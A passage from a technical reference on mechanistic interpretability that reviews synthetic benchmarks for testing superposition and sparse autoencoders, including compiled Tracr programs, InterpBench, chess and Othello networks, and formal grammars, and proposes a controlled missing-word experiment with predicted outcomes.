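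Researchers can also know a network's features if they wrote the program it runs. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. The compiler gives each variable in the program its own set of dimensions, perpendicular to all the others, so a compiled network has no superposition. The paper then compresses the network by training a single matrix that maps these dimensions into fewer, while all the other weights stay fixed.

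One program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". Its compiled network uses 14 dimensions, and compressing them to six did not hurt performance. With eight dimensions, the three variables needed for the answer mostly kept dimensions of their own. The compressed network dropped the inputs for the letters a, b and c, which the program doesn't need. The variables that mark a token's position, only one of which is active at a time, were stored in overlapping directions. The program determined which variables mattered, without importance weights assigned by hand. Principal component analysis, which doesn't depend on the task, did not separate the needed variables from the others.

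A second program sorts numbers. After compression, its network was still almost perfectly accurate, but the outputs of its layers had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original ones. The original network used a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, whereas the compressed network stored the position as a single number. Even this limited training replaced the features the developers had written.

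Bereska and colleagues found no superposition on two algorithmic tasks, reversing and sorting sequences, probably because the tasks lack sparsity. They compressed a compiled program for each task, adding a ReLU to filter interference, and expected to produce a range of superposition levels on which to validate their measure. Instead, the number of effective features settled at 12 for reversal, whose compiled network has 45 dimensions, and at 10 for sorting. In narrower networks the number fell with the width, and performance eventually collapsed. Transformers trained from scratch on these tasks settled at the same numbers. This is a better test than one in which superposition was bound to appear, because here it could have appeared and did not.

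Compiled weights look unlike trained ones. *InterpBench* (2024) tries to correct this with 85 transformers trained to carry out compiled programs and one trained on a circuit that researchers had proposed for GPT-2. Training continued until swapping a variable's activations between inputs always changed the output as it would in the program, and changing the parts with no assigned variable had no effect. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), the claim that these networks are more realistic than linearly compressed ones is based on this procedure. But the procedure also fixes where each variable must be, so the networks can't show where ordinary training would have put it.

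The procedure also often fails. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied it to 30 further programs, of which only eight were usable. For 21 of the others, the trained transformer did not reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and one program took too long to compile.

### Games

Board games have exact rules, so researchers can work out the state of the board even though the network is given only a list of moves. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studied two transformers with 512 dimensions each, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random Othello games. The team listed 768 properties for chess, one for each kind of piece on each square, and 128 for Othello.

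They scored autoencoders in two ways. Coverage is the average F1 of the best single latent for each property. Reconstruction is the F1 for rebuilding the whole board from latents that detect a property with at least 95% precision.

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
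| Autoencoder on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Unlike the verbal descriptions of latents, these scores separate trained networks from random ones, but they still need a control. Shi and colleagues report that reconstruction reached 0.52 in the first layer of the chess network, where probes find little information about the board. The score came from pieces still on their starting squares, and it fell to 0.01 when the team left those squares out.

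The chess result comes close to showing superposition in a network trained on human data. Probes recover almost all of the 768 properties, whose directions can't all be perpendicular in 512 dimensions. In Othello, there are only 128 properties, so 512 dimensions have room for all of them without overlap. But the chess properties are far from independent, since a square holds at most one piece and many pieces stay near where they started. Low-rank compression could therefore explain part of the result. Shuffling the pieces to remove these correlations would be difficult, because most shuffled boards could not arise from legal moves.

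Games may also lack the sparsity that superposition needs. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) examines an Othello network with 128 dimensions. In some layers, the number of active latents per token came close to 128, compared with 10 to 20 in a 512-dimensional layer of a language model. The researchers attribute this mainly to the game, but suspect they could have trained their autoencoders better.

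### Grammars and hidden factors

In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on three artificial languages: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and simple English sentences. More than 99% of the strings the networks produced were valid. The team found latents that tracked known variables, including bracket depth, adjectives, and whether exactly one more expression was needed to complete a string.

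The team then fixed the latents for the number of expressions and the mix of parts of speech at different values while the network generated text. Neither property of the text changed much. So the activations contained the variables, but the network did not use the latents that tracked them. The results also depended heavily on how the team normalised the data. With one type of autoencoder, replacing the English network's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction left anywhere from 0.4% to 92% of the output valid.

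A grammar's variables need not be single directions either. Hindupur and colleagues trained transformers on the same English grammar and found that the parts of speech formed clusters that occupied different numbers of dimensions.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) uses the design that gives a rival explanation the fairest chance of all these. Five hidden processes each emit a symbol at every step, and each combination of five symbols becomes one of 432 tokens. The transformer receives only the tokens, and nothing in them indicates that there are five processes. It is trained with cross-entropy to predict the next token.

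To predict well, the network must track the likely state of each process. In theory, its activations will vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions if it tracks all the combinations of states jointly, and in 5 × 2 = 10 if it tracks the processes separately. After training, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance, where joint tracking would have needed 135. The processes occupied perpendicular sets of dimensions. Networks 480 dimensions wide, which had room for either solution, gave similar results.

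This experiment doesn't test superposition, because ten dimensions fit easily into any of the networks. Testing it would require more processes than the network has room to separate. But each extra process multiplies the number of tokens, and ten processes with three symbols each would need 59,049 tokens. In a larger version, each token would have to depend on only a few of the processes.

| Design | What the experimenter still decides |
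|---|---|
| *SynthSAEBench* | The features, their statistics and their directions |
| *Sparse but Wrong* | The features and correlations, and that no directions overlap |
| Compressed *Tracr* programs | The program, and every weight except the compression |
| *InterpBench* | The program, and where in the network each variable must be |
| Chess and Othello | The list of properties to look for |
| Artificial grammars | The grammar and the variables to look for |
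| Hidden factors | The processes and how they combine into tokens |
| Word network in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* | Words as features, the copying task and the tied readout |

### A proposed experiment: find the missing word

The experiment described here is this reference's own proposal, and its predictions are untested. It uses the same word data as the last design in the table but replaces the copying task and the tied readout.

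Each input x has 10,000 coordinates, one per word, and describes a passage long enough to contain about 15 of the words. The training and test passages come from different articles. The experimenter removes one word from each passage at random, and the network has to identify it:

h = ReLU(Wx + c)

s = Vᵀh + b

L = −log [ exp(sₜ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) ]

Here t is the missing word, V is a separate set of weights for the readout, and the sum runs only over words that are absent from x. Without that restriction, the network could lower its loss by storing which words were present and ruling them out, which would be another form of copying. There are no importance weights, so a word matters only as far as it helps predict others, and discarding it does not directly raise the loss.

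One control is to shuffle each word's column across passages, which keeps the word's frequency pⱼ but makes the words independent. The probability that the missing word is j is then proportional to pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ), whichever other words are present, so a network can reach the lowest possible expected loss by setting bⱼ = log[pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ)] and ignoring h. Sparse, independent features are ideal for superposition when the task is copying, but in this task the network gains nothing by storing them. If training on shuffled data still produces a pattern in the encoder, it must come from the starting weights, the optimiser or chance. Shuffling also makes the number of words per passage less variable, so a second version should preserve the number of words in each passage.

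One experiment would keep the encoder's W and c at their random starting values and train only the readout. To show that *training* favours superposition, a study would have to find that decoders recover more from a trained encoder than from these random directions.

To measure what the network stores, the experimenter should use shuffled passages, so that a decoder can't guess a word like "Beatles" from the words around it. The experimenter keeps the trained encoder fixed, runs the shuffled passages through it, and fits decoders that recover each word from h. For independent features, the R² values of linear decoders add up to at most m, the number of hidden units. With 200 hidden units, linear decoders can therefore recover at most 250 words with an R² of 0.8 or more. Recovering more words that accurately requires a nonlinear decoder, which is possible in principle because sparse recovery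 needs a width on the order of k log(n/k), or about 98 for 15 active words. Since shuffled passages are unusual inputs, the experimenter should also insert single words into real passages.

The count should cover only the 1,000 words whose removal from the input raises the prediction loss most. An untrained encoder treats all words alike, so it might recover more of the words that don't help prediction than a trained encoder would. A copying network trained on the shuffled data should show superposition, so it can serve as a positive control. If the decoders don't detect superposition there, a negative result elsewhere is only weak evidence that it is absent.

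The experimenter would train ten networks at each of several widths, from 200 to 20,000 units, and report every run. At 10,000 units, each word could have its own neuron. Two words count as related if they occur together more often than they would by chance.

| Explanation | Prediction with 200 units | Prediction with 10,000 units or more | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Nonlinear decoders recover well over 250 of the 1,000 words, and more than from an untrained encoder | Unrelated words stop sharing neurons | A count of 250 or less, or no higher than for the untrained encoder |
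| Low-rank compression | Related words share neurons, and nonlinear decoders hardly improve on linear ones | The loss is no lower than at a much smaller width | Accurate recovery of many more than 250 words, with most sharing between unrelated words |
| Incidental sharing | Some unrelated words share neurons, and the pairs differ between seeds | Such pairs remain, and their number roughly halves when the width doubles | No such pairs at 10,000 units, or a lower loss when one word of each pair gets its own neuron |

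The halving comes from the n²/4m formula for a copying network with a penalty on its activations, so the trend is a more reasonable prediction than the exact number. More than one explanation could be right. For example, the network might compress common words by topic and store rare names in superposition, so the experimenter should report results separately for common and rare words.

The whole experiment should then be repeated with squared and fourth-power error on the same target. If the count passes 250 under only one loss, the conclusion applies only to that loss. The experiment should also be repeated with passages of about 5 and 50 words, as well as 15, because nothing in a language model corresponds to passage length.

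### What more natural data cost

The proposal still treats words as the features. If the network instead stored thousands of hidden quantities, such as the time of year, in superposition, the count would still be low. A low count would therefore be evidence only against superposition of *words*, whichever words were on the list.

Each step towards natural data makes an autoencoder's results harder to check. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso know all 16,384 of their features, so they can count exactly how many an autoencoder missed. In chess, an unexplained latent might be a mistake or a property that the team did not list. Probes help with the opposite problem, when an autoencoder does poorly on a property that is on the list. They scored below 0.95 on six of the 15 strategic concepts that the chess team tested. The autoencoders did worst on the same six, probably because the network itself represents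 them poorly. For ordinary text, there is no complete list of features to check against.

A sensible compromise is to develop a measurement where the features are known, then apply it unchanged where they aren't. A measurement that fails on the known features can be ruled out, but one that succeeds may still fail on text. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest going further by building synthetic datasets on different assumptions about representation and checking which one makes autoencoders behave as they do on language models. One dataset could contain superposition, while another with the same feature frequencies and correlations could store its features at right angles. A fair comparison would require fixing both datasets before looking at the language model, because a dataset with enough adjustable settings can be made to resemble almost anything.
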